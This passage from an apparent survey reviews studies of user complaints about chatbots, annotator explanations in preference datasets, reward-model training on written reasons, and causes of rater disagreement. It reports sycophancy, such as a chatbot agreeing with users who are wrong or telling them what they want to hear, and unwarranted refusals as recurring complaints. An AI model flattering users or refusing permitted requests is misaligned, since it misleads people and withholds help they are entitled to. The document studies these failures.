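The results cover only American political issues, which the researchers selected and divided into two sides, and some of the complaints are specific to that setting. One of the 22 reasons is that an answer centered on one group, such as women in a discussion of diversity programs, and another is that it excused breaking the law. Participants read a single answer to somebody else's question and could not reply. They had no task of their own to finish, so they had little reason to complain that an answer didn't do what they needed.

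## Users' complaints about their own conversations with chatbots

Unlike the PARETO participants, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter or code usually knows whether the response meets their needs. When people complain about their own conversations, they mention misread requests, shallow content, excess length and unfinished tasks far more often than political bias. Researchers have collected such complaints by asking people to look back through their chats, questioning them right after a conversation, and studying their follow-up messages to the chatbot.

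### ChatGPT users looking back at their chats

For *Understanding Users’ Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) took their list of complaints from earlier research. They searched for papers on the limitations of language models and kept 59 that dealt with problems a user might notice in a response. Two researchers independently labeled the problems and then agreed on 19 codes, which the whole team grouped into seven categories.

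The team then asked people to look through their last 30 days of ChatGPT conversations and submit at least two that contained a dissatisfying response. For each response, participants ticked one or more of the seven categories, or "other", rated the severity of each problem from 1 to 10, and explained it in their own words. The 107 users who took part submitted 511 responses. The researchers then removed some conversations, including those that participants barely remembered, those held for fun or to test the chatbot, and those with a version other than GPT-3.5. This left 377 responses from 94 users.

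| Category | Ticks | Share of all 522 ticks | Share of the 377 responses | Average severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread intent, instructions or context | 168 | 32% | 45% | 5.6 |
| Shallow or unoriginal content | 107 | 21% | 28% | 5.1 |
| Format and attitude | 106 | 20% | 28% | 6.1 |
| Inaccurate or inconsistent information | 83 | 16% | 22% | 6.5 |
| Unclear reasoning behind the response | 27 | 5% | 7% | 4.8 |
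| Refusal to answer | 27 | 5% | 7% | 6.4 |
| Unlawful, harmful or biased content | 4 | 1% | 1% | 6.3 |

Kim and colleagues report each complaint's share of all ticks, but shares of responses are easier to interpret. Participants complained of misread intent in 45% of the responses they submitted, often alongside another complaint. Some people submitted many more responses than others, so the researchers also calculated an average for each user. Misread intent was still the most common complaint, at 47% of a typical user's disliked responses.

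Participants saw descriptions of the seven categories before they searched their histories. This probably helped them recall problems they would otherwise have forgotten, but it also directed them to the kinds of problem on the list. The figures also do not show how often ChatGPT disappoints people, because every participant had to find examples.

The ChatGPT users ticked the category that includes bias only four times, whereas one-sidedness was the leading complaint about ordinary AI answers in PARETO. This is unsurprising because the ranking of complaints depends heavily on what people use the chatbot for, and the ChatGPT users were mostly writing, programming or looking things up.

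Users' complaints also vary with how much they say they know about language models. Participants who said they knew little complained more often of shallow or unoriginal content (27% of the complaints they ticked, against 18% among the more knowledgeable). Those who said they knew more complained more often about format (25% against 15%) and accuracy (17% against 12%), perhaps because they catch more errors. The paper's abstract reverses the accuracy result. The statistical test treated every tick as independent, so a few people who submitted many responses could account for part of the difference between the groups.

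The categories are too broad to show how common sycophancy was. Kim and colleagues put it under both accuracy and format and attitude, presumably because a chatbot that agrees with a mistaken user is both wrong and too deferential. Participants ticked whole categories, and neither description mentioned agreement with the user. Format and attitude also included tone and excess length, so the 28% for that category doesn't measure how many responses were too long.

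### Voice assistants after a ten-minute conversation

Gan, Held and Yang (2026), in *Putting HUMANS first*, counted complaints about length separately. They had 776 people in the United States each talk to one of seven voice assistants for up to ten minutes. About a fifth of the conversations were free chat. In the rest, participants followed a scenario, such as planning a week of healthy meals or booking a flight, so most weren't trying to meet a need of their own.

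Afterward, participants rated five qualities from 1 to 6 and explained their ratings. Of the 741 who left comments, 621 expressed dissatisfaction or suggested an improvement. GPT-5.2 summarized each of these 621 comments, created 25 categories from the summaries, and sorted each summary into an average of about 2.5 categories. The table shows 12 of these categories.

| Complaint | Share of the 621 comments |
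|---|---|
| Robotic or unnatural speech | 42.8% |
| Failed to carry out the task | 23.7% |
| Slow to respond | 23.0% |
| Stilted conversation | 18.8% |
| Too wordy | 17.2% |
| Unhelpful approach | 15.3% |
| Misunderstood the user's intent | 13.2% |
| Looping, stalling or not responding | 11.3% |
| Incomplete answers | 6.3% |
| Incorrect or unreliable information | 4.7% |
| Too agreeable, no critical pushback | 2.3% |
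| Bias, defensiveness or lack of trust | 0.8% |

Many of the complaints must have been mild. Participants saw instructions on the rating page to be critical and to reserve the top score for truly outstanding experiences, and anyone who gave 5 out of 6 still had to explain why they had taken off a point. The 621 comments are therefore not comparable with PARETO's low-rated comments, which came only from people who strongly disliked an answer.

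Excess length may be a bigger problem in speech than in writing because a listener cannot skim. The survey may also have prompted complaints about wordiness, because its naturalness rating covered conciseness. The share of dissatisfied comments about wordiness ranged from 8% for GPT-4o-mini-audio to 27% for Qwen3-Omni. Yet GPT-4o-mini-audio had the second-lowest overall satisfaction of the seven assistants, so avoiding this complaint was not enough to please people. Experiments that vary length directly are a better test of its effect than these comments.

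### Misread requests and generic answers

Misread intent was the most common complaint among the ChatGPT users but only the seventh most common among the voice-assistant users. This may be partly because the ChatGPT study defined the category more widely, as failures to reflect the user's "intent, instruction, or context". Gan and colleagues had separate categories for poor instruction following (2.4%) and losing track of context (1.9%). Together with misread intent, these would total at most 17.5%, so the wider definition cannot explain most of the gap. The voice assistants also ran on newer models than GPT-3.5, and participants who followed a scenario had clear goals to state. The two studies differ in too many ways to show whether chatbots have become better at understanding requests.

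Some of the ChatGPT users may have ticked the misread intent category as a general complaint that the response was not what they wanted. Kim and colleagues found that users often ticked it together with each other category. When users ticked unclear reasoning or harmful content, they also ticked misread intent more than half the time.

Other participants had probably left something important out of their requests. Overall, participants most often tried to fix a problem by giving more detailed instructions, context or conditions, although those who complained of inaccuracy tended to point out or correct the error instead. Participants rated giving more detail the most effective approach, at 6.0 out of 10. If a chatbot gives a poor dinner suggestion because it does not know that guests are coming, a rater who reads only the original request would have no reason to say the chatbot misread it,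 but the user, who knows about the guests, may blame the chatbot for not asking.

Complaints of generic content are harder to count. Kim and colleagues combined "too general", "lacks originality" and "lacks information" in one category, although a response can be original and still lack information. Gan and colleagues had no category for generic answers, and their closest ones, incomplete answers and unhelpful approaches, include many other failures. A generic response may also result from a misreading, as when someone asks for advice about a particular job application and gets advice that would suit any applicant.

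### Frequency and severity

Inaccuracy was only the fourth most common complaint among ChatGPT users, but participants rated it the most severe on average. The evidence for a full ranking by severity is weak. Kim and colleagues report only one statistically significant pairwise difference, between inaccuracy (6.5) and shallow or unoriginal content (5.1). Refusals and formatting problems scored nearly as high as inaccuracy, and the average for harmful content is based on four ratings.

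Multiplying the number of ticks by the average severity gives a rough measure of total annoyance. Misread intent still comes first, with 31%, followed by format and attitude with 22%. Accuracy had the highest average severity, but the weighting only brings it level with shallow or unoriginal content, at 18% each. The calculation assumes that a problem rated 8 is twice as bad as one rated 4, which participants may not have meant.

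These ratings measure how annoyed people were by problems they noticed. A user who believes a false medical claim won't report it as a problem, so it gets no rating, even though it could do far more harm than a badly formatted list.

Gan and colleagues did not ask how serious each complaint was, but their ratings offer indirect evidence. Robotic speech was the most common complaint, yet of the four specific qualities rated, naturalness had the weakest correlation with overall satisfaction, at 0.63, compared with 0.77 for response quality and 0.78 for task effectiveness. GPT-4o-audio had the highest satisfaction of the seven assistants even though it drew the most complaints about slow responses. People apparently readily complain about an unnatural voice or a delay, but forgive it if the assistant does what they need.

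The paper nevertheless concludes that naturalness, conciseness and appropriate formality "drive 78.9% of user dissatisfaction". That figure is the number of mentions of robotic speech, stilted conversation and wordiness (490) divided by the number of comments (621), so a comment that mentions all three problems is counted three times. Only 56.7% of the comments mention at least one of these problems. Neither percentage shows what caused the dissatisfaction, because people can mention a flaw that made little difference to their opinion.

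### Problems that users do not report

Many errors draw no complaint. *Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot* (See and Manning, 2021) studied Chirpy Cardinal, a Stanford chatbot that people in the United States could talk to through Amazon's Alexa in 2019 and 2020. Users were unpaid and could leave at any time. The researchers looked for signs of dissatisfaction in what users said next, rather than asking them for reasons. Signs included asking what the bot meant, criticizing it, saying it had misheard or repeated itself, objecting to a personal question, and asking to stop.

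An annotator checked 100 of the bot's turns for errors without seeing the users' replies, and found at least one error in 53. Users expressed dissatisfaction immediately after only 8 of those 53 turns (15%, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points). Some patiently corrected the bot, for example by explaining what it means to clean a room. Other users objected when the bot had made no obvious mistake. According to the Stanford AI Lab, users' expectations about which personal questions were appropriate varied widely.

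Explicit complaints about repetition were the rarest type, at 0.03% of replies. Yet See and Manning found that repetition by the bot was the error users tolerated least. It predicted six of the eight types of dissatisfaction, including offensive language and requests to change the subject or stop. Logical errors did not significantly predict any type. A developer who counted only explicit complaints would therefore underestimate how much repetition bothers users.

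Chirpy used a model that is small by current standards, and people may react differently to newer chatbots. But the ChatGPT users often kept quiet too. In about a third of cases they made no further attempt to fix the problem, and some ended the conversation because of it. This was especially common after refusals, harmful content and responses with unclear reasoning.

In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people about why they give chatbots so little feedback, by which the researchers mostly meant corrections typed into the chat. In an earlier analysis they cite, only about 4% of about a million ChatGPT conversations contained any feedback. Several interviewees struggled to describe what was wrong. One said, "I know what I want semantically, but I can't phrase it". Others found it quicker to repeat the request, start a new chat or do the work themselves,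 and some of the less experienced users did not know they could give feedback. The feedback people did give was often vague, such as "Improve the flow".

Half of the interviewees described or supported complaints about sycophancy, such as a chatbot agreeing with them when they were wrong. One was uncomfortable that ChatGPT "just tells me what I want to hear". In the voice-assistant study, only 2.3% of the comments were complaints of this kind. The interviewees had much longer experience to draw on, and they had been discussing how chatbots fail. An assistant has few chances to agree with a false belief in a ten-minute conversation about booking a flight, and a user who doesn't know the belief is false won't notice when it does.

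Sharma and colleagues argue that a thumbs-down button or an empty text box is not enough to get useful feedback. They built a chat interface that let people attach comments to particular passages and open a panel where the model generated clarifying questions. In a test, 20 participants gave more frequent and better feedback with it than with ordinary ChatGPT. But they had to spend at least 20 minutes on each writing task, so they had more reason to persist than someone with a quick question.

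Another approach is to infer dissatisfaction from a user's next message. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 824 user messages from the English-language conversations that Kim and colleagues collected. Of these, 17.8% came right after a response that the user had reported as dissatisfying. The best methods for picking out these messages scored about 33%, on a measure where random guessing scores 17.8% and a perfect method scores 100%.

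Users' follow-up messages were surprisingly little help in detecting dissatisfaction. One of the best methods scored 33.1% when given only the user's message and 32.0% when given only the chatbot's preceding response. Some dissatisfaction is obvious to a human reader, as when a user asked for an Instagram profile text and then replied "SHORTER". But many follow-up messages look the same whether or not the user is happy. The labels are also imperfect, because Saito and colleagues had to count a response as unsatisfactory whenever the user did not report it as satisfactory. Users who leave after a bad response also send no follow-up message to analyze.

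See and Manning trained a model to predict whether a reply from Chirpy would dissatisfy the user. Its predictions correlated only weakly with actual dissatisfaction, but they were still of some use in choosing replies. For 270 conversations, a human evaluator compared the reply that the model rated least likely to dissatisfy the user with a random alternative. The evaluator preferred the model's choice in 46% of cases and the random one in 36%, and had no preference in the rest.

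### What a menu of reasons can record

Many chatbots have a thumbs-down button, and some then offer the user a short menu of reasons. The ChatGPT study similarly used seven categories, but the researchers could compare each tick with the user's explanation and the conversation. They moved 14 "other" answers into listed categories and corrected 11 ticks that did not fit the explanation, which together affected about 5% of the ticks. They looked for wrong ticks only when a participant had chosen a single category, so the true error rate could be higher. A company that collects ticks without explanations would find it harder to spot such mistakes.

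A fixed menu is most useful for tracking changes. If the share of users who tick "inaccurate" doubles after an update, and the wording and order of the options haven't changed, developers have a good reason to investigate, and they can start with the responses that people marked. A change in the wording or order could produce a similar jump.

If a menu option covers several problems, as "format and attitude" covers length and sycophancy, a tick does not show which one the user meant. Users who find no suitable option must choose "other", pick the closest match or give up. A user who ticks "inaccurate" believes the response was wrong, but may be mistaken. Unless users can also rate severity, a misplaced comma and a dangerous error count the same.

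The resulting percentages describe only people who pressed the button and then gave a reason. Suppose 10% of users who notice a factual error press thumbs-down, but only 2% of users who find a response too long do so. If both problems were equally common, the menu would record five times as many complaints about errors. Collecting more data this way would not correct the imbalance, because it would still leave out the people who said nothing.

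### Four complaints about copying

A user who writes "it just copied" may mean that the chatbot repeated the prompt or something it had said earlier, reproduced someone else's text, or simply wrote something unoriginal. These complaints need different fixes, but the studies of users' own conversations mostly combine them with other problems or leave them out.

| Complaint | ChatGPT users | Voice-assistant users | Alexa users |
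|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated the prompt | No category | No category | No category |
| Repeated itself | Within shallow or unoriginal content | Within looping, stalling or not responding | Separate category |
| Reproduced a source | No category | No category | No category |
| Was unoriginal | Within shallow or unoriginal content | No category | No category |

None of the three studies has a category for responses that merely restate the prompt. A ChatGPT user with this complaint might have ticked shallow content or misread intent. See and Manning recorded a related error in 12 of the 100 turns they checked, where the bot asked for information the user had already given. But that error suggests the bot ignored the user's words, which is almost the opposite of copying them.

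Only See and Manning count self-repetition separately, both as an error and as a complaint. Gan and colleagues' looping category also includes assistants that stalled or did not respond. It may miss some repetition, because they quote a complaint that an assistant "kept repeating herself over and over again" as an example of stilted conversation. One of Sharma and colleagues' interviewees described a chatbot that apologized for an answer and then gave the same answer again.

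None of the three studies lists complaints about chatbots reproducing a source, and PARETO counts plagiarism only as part of a general distrust of AI. This is weak evidence about how often chatbots reproduce published text, because most users would not recognize the original. The author of the original is the person most likely to object, but may never see the conversation.

Unoriginality was one of the codes under shallow content in the ChatGPT study, so it has no separate figure. A response can be unoriginal without copying any particular text, for example by using a plot found in hundreds of other stories. To separate the four complaints, a survey would have to ask users what they thought the chatbot had copied and from where.

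## Reasons written by paid annotators for training data

Users rarely explain what was wrong with a response, so companies that want many explanations pay annotators to write them. These annotators follow instructions that rank the qualities of a good response and sometimes prescribe the wording of the explanation. Their comments are fuller and more uniform than those of ordinary users, but it is harder to tell whether a comment reflects the annotator's own opinion or a rule they have learned to apply.

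OpenAI's labeling form for InstructGPT, from 2022, relied on boxes. About 40 contractors gave each response an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it. They could mark that a response:

- failed to do the requested task, ignored a constraint in the instructions, or made up facts
- was inappropriate for a customer assistant
- contained sexual or violent content, encouraged violence or self-harm, denigrated a protected group, or gave harmful advice
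- expressed an opinion or a moral judgment

The form had no box for a response that was too long, too generic or too ready to agree. These faults could still affect training, because OpenAI trained the reward model on the contractors' rankings, not on the boxes.

### Free-text explanations in HelpSteer2-Preference

For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues, most of them at the chip maker Nvidia, hired annotators through the data-labeling company Scale AI. Three to five people judged each pair independently. After rating both responses on the five scales and choosing the better one, each annotator explained the choice in a free-text box. They received little guidance for the explanation beyond a request to call the responses "@Response 1" and "@Response 2".

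The annotators received much more guidance on how to choose. The researchers told them to weigh instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. They had to favor a response that pushed back on a false premise, penalize unnecessary length, and pick the shorter response in a tie. The guidelines also contained sample judgments with explanations. In one, the much longer of two correct descriptions of photosynthesis is rated better because of its style, formatting and additional facts.

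The explanations averaged about 100 words, and nearly all discussed both responses. Most annotators gave their verdict in the first sentence, and about a quarter repeated it in the last. However, 7.6% of the explanations contained no overall verdict. Some of these only listed strengths and weaknesses, and others described the two responses as equal, which the form did not allow as a choice. The researchers dropped these because they wanted a format that software could read easily. The remaining 24,698 explanations therefore make annotators look somewhat more decided than they were.

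### What annotators value and what they learn to mention

To find out what the explanations were about, the researchers gave them to a language model with a yes-or-no question for each of the 24 factors from the earlier sycophancy study. They then sorted the factors into three groups.

| Group | Number of factors | Explanations that mention the group | Most common factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the dataset's five rating scales | 11 | 90.1% | Informative (63.7%), well written (38.0%), relevant (36.7%) |
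| Style | 10 | 5.9% | Engaging (2.7%), friendly (1.4%) |
| Sycophancy | 3 | 1.4% | Matches the prompt's writing style (1.0%), agrees with views stated in the prompt (0.3%) |

Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that their guidance worked and that annotators concentrated on substance. The figures are better evidence for that conclusion than for any claim about what annotators value. Each annotator had just rated both responses on the five scales, and had studied guidelines and sample explanations that used much the same vocabulary, so it would be surprising if they had written about something else. An annotator who liked a friendly tone also had a professional reason not to mention it, since friendliness was not among the listed grounds for preferring a response.

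The grouping widens the gap because the first group includes very broad factors, such as "informative", that could apply to almost any comparison, while the three sycophancy factors are narrow. Also, a response can agree with the user's opinions only if the prompt reveals some, and a request to describe photosynthesis doesn't. The 0.3% is therefore weak evidence about how annotators react to agreement when they see it.

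Annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. The researchers could not tell whether stronger models had written more of the second responses or annotators had favored whichever response they read last. If reading order did influence the choices, the written explanations would not show it, because annotators don't give order as a reason.

An experiment could test whether annotators' reasons reflect their own values or their instructions by giving two groups different guidelines for the same pairs of responses. If the groups made the same choices but gave different reasons, the reasons would mostly reflect the guidelines. If their choices also differed, the guidelines would have changed what the annotators rewarded, and their reasons might be accurate.

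### Prescribed explanations in HelpSteer3-Preference

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the next dataset in the series, is larger and has much stricter rules about wording. It contains judgments on 40,476 pairs of responses from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science questions, work experience in software engineering to judge code, and fluency to judge responses in languages other than English.

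Annotators gave reasons in three forms. They ticked boxes for any of 12 faults, including missing information, unwarranted refusal, repetition, irrelevant material and failure to address a false premise in the prompt, which is close to sycophancy. They also explained each response's helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words, without referring to the other response. Finally, they justified their choice between the two in 10 to 50 words. The justification had to open with a set formula, such as "@Response 1 is slightly better than @Response 2", and could not contain vague statements, lists, links or first-person phrases such as "I think that".

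These rules make the justifications easy to compare and process automatically, and the ban on vagueness should produce more usable complaints than "not very good". But the rules also remove information. Annotators who can't use the first person have to present their taste as a property of the response, so "I found it cold" becomes "it lacks warmth". Because they can write only a sentence or two, most will give the reason that is easiest to defend and leave out the others.

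The paper reports no counts for the 12 boxes. It analyzes the justifications by keyword search, using the same word lists the team had used for HelpSteer2-Preference. The table includes the team's two keyword counts for the older dataset and the earlier classification by a language model.

| Quality mentioned | HelpSteer2, keywords (2024 count) | HelpSteer2, keywords (2025 count) | HelpSteer2, language model | HelpSteer3, keywords |
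|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 11.0% | 39.2% | 77.5% | 16.5% |
| Correctness | 12.9% | 67.7% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| Coherence | 3.5% | 66.5% | 30.3% | 49.5% |
| Complexity | 0.6% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 9.2% |
| Verbosity | 4.0% | 46.5% | 23.6% | 31.2% |

The two keyword counts for HelpSteer2 are hard to reconcile. For coherence, the second is 19 times the first, and neither paper explains the difference. The first count used one explanation per pair and the second apparently used all of them, but that could not produce a gap that large. The second count is more plausible, since few people could write 100 words comparing two responses without using "clear", "relevant", "list" or another of the coherence words. But it probably overstates how often annotators cited coherence, because an annotator may write "list" only because the user had asked for one.

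Comparisons between the two datasets are also unreliable, because longer explanations have more room for keywords. The average justification was 483 characters long in HelpSteer2-Preference and 215 in HelpSteer3-Preference. In the part of HelpSteer3 that covers languages other than English, the average was 144, and annotators mentioned every quality less often than in the other parts. Comparisons among the English-language parts are more reliable. Annotators mentioned correctness in 62.4% of justifications for science questions and 49.4% for general ones, as one would expect.

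Instructions may have affected the annotators' justifications for code. Wang and colleagues asked these annotators to check whether the code contained enough comments for a reader to follow it. Words about length and detail appear in 38.0% of their justifications, compared with 31.3% for general questions, and the researchers attribute the difference to that instruction. Code differs from general questions in many other ways, so this is weak evidence at best.

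The annotators' choices followed the guidelines less closely than the wording of their reasons did. Their instructions were that length should normally have no direct effect on their choice, and that they should slightly prefer the shorter response in a tie. Yet the responses they chose were longer on average in every part of the dataset, by 3.6% for languages other than English, 8.7% for general questions, 10.6% for science and 19.4% for code. The longer responses may have been more complete, which the guidelines do reward. But a reward model learns from the choices, not the guidelines. When the team used a reward model based on the English-language parts to train a chatbot, the average length of its responses on one benchmark rose from 1,828 to 6,920 characters.

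### Reasons in PRISM, Community Alignment and ELOQUENT

Other projects have collected reasons from people with less training, or in a form designed for another purpose. PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, recorded the views of 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants wrote their own prompts, scored competing responses from 1 to 100, and continued the conversation with the model they had scored highest. Afterward, they rated that model on seven attributes, including factuality, creativity and fluency, and rated how much each attribute had mattered to their choice. They also commented freely on the whole conversation.

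With the two sets of ratings, a participant can report that a response was factual and also that this had little to do with choosing it. Other forms combine these claims. Participants also knew what they wanted from the prompt, while a paid annotator has to guess. However, a comment on a whole conversation is hard to match to a particular pair of responses, and the importance ratings still depend on people knowing why they chose a response.

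For Community Alignment, released in 2025, researchers at Meta and elsewhere collected nearly 200,000 comparisons from people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose the best of four responses and sometimes explained their choice in their own words. Movva and colleagues checked these explanations against their inferred features. The explanations are useful for that purpose because participants did not have to choose from a preset list of qualities, and they also allow comparisons between countries. But the choices that participants explained may differ from the ones they did not.

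*Overview of the Preference Prediction Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 lab* (Mikhailov, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which teams built systems to predict annotators' judgments and explain them. Fifteen experienced annotators, all native English speakers, compared pairs of responses to 125 prompts, for a total of 1,242 comparisons. They judged relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality separately, choosing one response, "both are good" or "both are bad" for each, and wrote an explanation for every judgment.

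The best officially ranked system predicted 57% of the judgments correctly on average, compared with 25% for random guessing. Its accuracy was 94% for safety and 75% for truthfulness, but 46% for relevance, 39% for overall quality and 30% for naturalness. If most responses were safe and truthful, a system could score well on those two criteria by usually answering "both are good". On overall quality, the organizers' simple baseline did better than the best officially ranked system, at 50%.

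Explanations were harder to predict. GPT-4o judged that 33% of the winner's explanations agreed with the human ones. The second-placed system predicted choices better than the baseline did (39% against 30%), but its explanations agreed with the human ones less often (18% against 24%). A system can evidently get better at predicting people's choices without getting better at giving their reasons. The measure is strict, though, because a system would get no credit for a different but valid reason for the same choice.

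| Dataset | Raters | Reasons requested | What the reasons can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Trained annotators | Free text, about 100 words | Finding out how annotators apply guidelines; training models |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Trained annotators, many of them specialists | Fault boxes, two kinds of structured text | Diagnosing specific faults; training models |
| PRISM | Participants from many countries, with their own prompts | Ratings of seven attributes, open comment | Comparing what people call important with what they choose |
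| Community Alignment | Participants in five countries | Free text for some choices | Finding reasons that no list anticipated |
| ELOQUENT 2025 | 15 experienced annotators | Text for judgments on five criteria | Testing whether systems can reproduce human explanations |

### Training models on written reasons

Written reasons should help a model learn what to reward, because a comment such as "it gives the correct date" can show which quality mattered to a rater, while the rater's choice alone cannot. How much they have helped has depended heavily on how researchers use them.

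Wang and colleagues tried the most direct method on HelpSteer2-Preference, training a language model to read a pair of responses, write an explanation like the annotators' and then name the better response. For comparison, they trained the same model to name the better response without explaining. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

| What the model learned to write | Overall | Easy chat | Hard chat | Safety | Math and code |
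|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation and verdict | 88.1% | 94.4% | 82.2% | 90.9% | 84.9% |
| Verdict sentence only | 88.4% | 96.4% | 78.7% | 93.4% | 85.3% |
| The choice alone | 90.0% | 96.1% | 80.0% | 93.1% | 90.9% |

The explanations lowered overall accuracy by 1.9 points. About three quarters of that loss came from math and code, which are very different from the general questions the annotators had explained. The model with full explanations did best on hard chat, the category closest to the annotators' work. The researchers suggest that a model may infer why one response is better more effectively on its own than by copying people's explanations. They also caution that the dataset was small and the explanations loosely structured. For each method, they reported the best of several saved versions, chosen by its score on the benchmark itself, so differences of a point or two may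 not mean much.

More recent work uses human comments to check a model's explanations instead of giving it text to imitate. Many developers now train models to write a critique of both responses before choosing one, and reward them when the choice is right. But with only two options, a model can be right by luck or for a bad reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compared such critiques with the human comments in HelpSteer3. Even when the model chose the right response, the main points of its critique failed to match the human's in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The paper treats these critiques as flawed, although some may have contained a good reason that the annotator did not mention.

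The team, at Alibaba, then trained models with a bonus. A wrong choice scored 0, a right choice scored 1, and a right choice scored somewhat more if the main points of the model's critique matched the human comment. Most of the training pairs had no human comment, so the team trained a second model to predict the bonus for those. Accuracy improved on all seven benchmarks, by 0.4 to 3.2 points, and the average rose from 61.6% to 63.4%. The paper's summary table suggests a larger gain because its 64.8% for the new method leaves out one benchmark. The models' critiques also became more specific, using words such as "incorrect" and "unrelated" more often and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often. In an earlier test, the researchers gave the bonus only on pairs with human comments and rewarded the choice alone on the rest, which worked worse than ignoring the comments altogether.

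*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods on two small models. The dataset had 60,000 pairs with recorded choices, 12,000 of which also had human comments from HelpSteer3. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitating the human comments | 61.4% | 65.2% |
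| Reward for the right choice only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Bonus for consistency with the comments | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| The Alibaba team's method | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

Imitation again did worse than choice-only training, though it used only the 12,000 pairs with comments. The consistency bonus used the same 12,000 pairs and came within a point of choice-only training on all 60,000, so the comments may have made up for some of the missing data. The Alibaba team's method used every pair, but its advantage over choice-only training almost disappeared on one model, and it did slightly worse on the other.

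EnGRICH gained about three points on both. In this method, a large language model first breaks each human comment down into key points that a good critique should cover. A smaller model learns to write such points for new pairs, and another checks a critique against them. If the critique gets m points right, omits u and misstates e, its score is

2m / (2m + u + 2e).

A critique that gets two of four points right, omits one and misstates one scores 4/7, or about 0.57. Omitting the misstated point as well would have raised the score to 4/6, or about 0.67, so misstating a point lowers the score more than omitting it. The score is added as a bonus only when the model makes the right choice. When every attempt at a pair ends in the wrong choice, the model is shown which points it missed or got wrong and tries again.

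To test how much the human comments contributed, Li and colleagues repeated the training with comments on none, 3,000, 6,000 or all 12,000 of the pairs, using the same 60,000 choices each time. Accuracy rose with the number of comments. This is the best evidence so far that written reasons contain usable information beyond the choice, but it is not conclusive. Qwen3.7-Max, the large model that extracted the key points, may have added information about what makes a response good that was not in the comments, and each additional comment gave it more key points to write. A stricter test would have Qwen3.7-Max write key points for the same pairs without seeing the comments, but the paper's main results don't include this comparison.

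Even a clear gain in accuracy would not show that annotators report their reasons correctly. A comment is useful for training if it points to a real difference in quality between the responses, but the annotator may have noticed that difference only after choosing, while looking for something to write.

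## Why raters disagree about the same pair of responses

Even trained annotators often disagree about which of two responses is better. Developers usually treat the minority's choices as noise and train the reward model on the majority's. That is reasonable if the minority made mistakes, but some of them may have wanted a different kind of response. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of these disagreements by reading pairs on which annotators had split.

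### Ten causes of disagreement

The pairs came from two datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs and could declare a tie. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, annotators scored the responses for helpfulness, and the researchers treated the response an annotator scored higher as that annotator's choice. They called a pair divergent if annotators preferred different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. About 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divergent.

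Three of the researchers then worked out why raters disagreed. They drew up a list of causes from 100 random divergent pairs in each dataset and tested it on 50 more from each. They could assign more than one cause to a pair.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
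| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements, broken output and other errors | 14% | 24% |

The percentages are shares of divergent pairs, so verbosity contributed to disagreement in about 15% of all MultiPref pairs and 11% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. The percentages are also based on at most 150 pairs per dataset, so those for verbosity have a margin of error of at least eight percentage points.

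For example, the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a type of database software) is unclear. One response described itself as a server, and the other imitated a server's screen and waited for a command. The four refusal categories seem to overlap, since two describe the grounds for refusing and the other two describe the kind of comparison. These categories are more common in MultiPref, which includes prompts from a dataset about harmful requests.

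Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes, but these explanations are the researchers', not the annotators' own. When the researchers coded the same pairs independently, Cohen's kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, which is respectable given that two coders had to choose exactly the same set of causes to count as agreeing. They could still have agreed on the wrong causes.

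Research on a different task suggests caution in inferring why raters chose as they did. In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, two linguists listed reasons people disagree about whether one sentence follows from another. When annotators explained their own answers in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), their reasons differed from the linguists' in important ways. In about 13% of cases, annotators gave the same answer but had understood the text differently. Raters who agree on the better AI response may likewise have different reasons for choosing it.

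The taxonomy also lacks a comparison group. Most pairs of responses differ in length or format, so a researcher who looks for a cause of disagreement will usually find a plausible one, even if an annotator just clicked the wrong button. Applying the taxonomy to pairs on which annotators agreed would show whether differences in length are more common when annotators disagree.

We also can't tell from the responses whether an annotator was tired or had misunderstood the instructions. *Beyond Consensus* by Xu and Jurgens (2026), a survey of more than 110 works, traces disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators. Nearly all of Zhang and colleagues' ten causes are properties of the prompt or the responses. The exception is errors, which covers annotators who missed a mistake and those who noticed it but thought it unimportant.

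### Length as a reason for and against

Zhang and colleagues found that individual raters often disagree about how much detail they want, although studies of average preferences usually find that raters favor longer responses. One MultiPref prompt was about whether a gold or a silver necklace is a better gift. One response discussed style, personal preference and other factors in 356 words, while the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Someone about to buy a necklace may want the full list, and someone who is only curious may find it tedious. Both could truthfully give length as the reason for their opposite choices.

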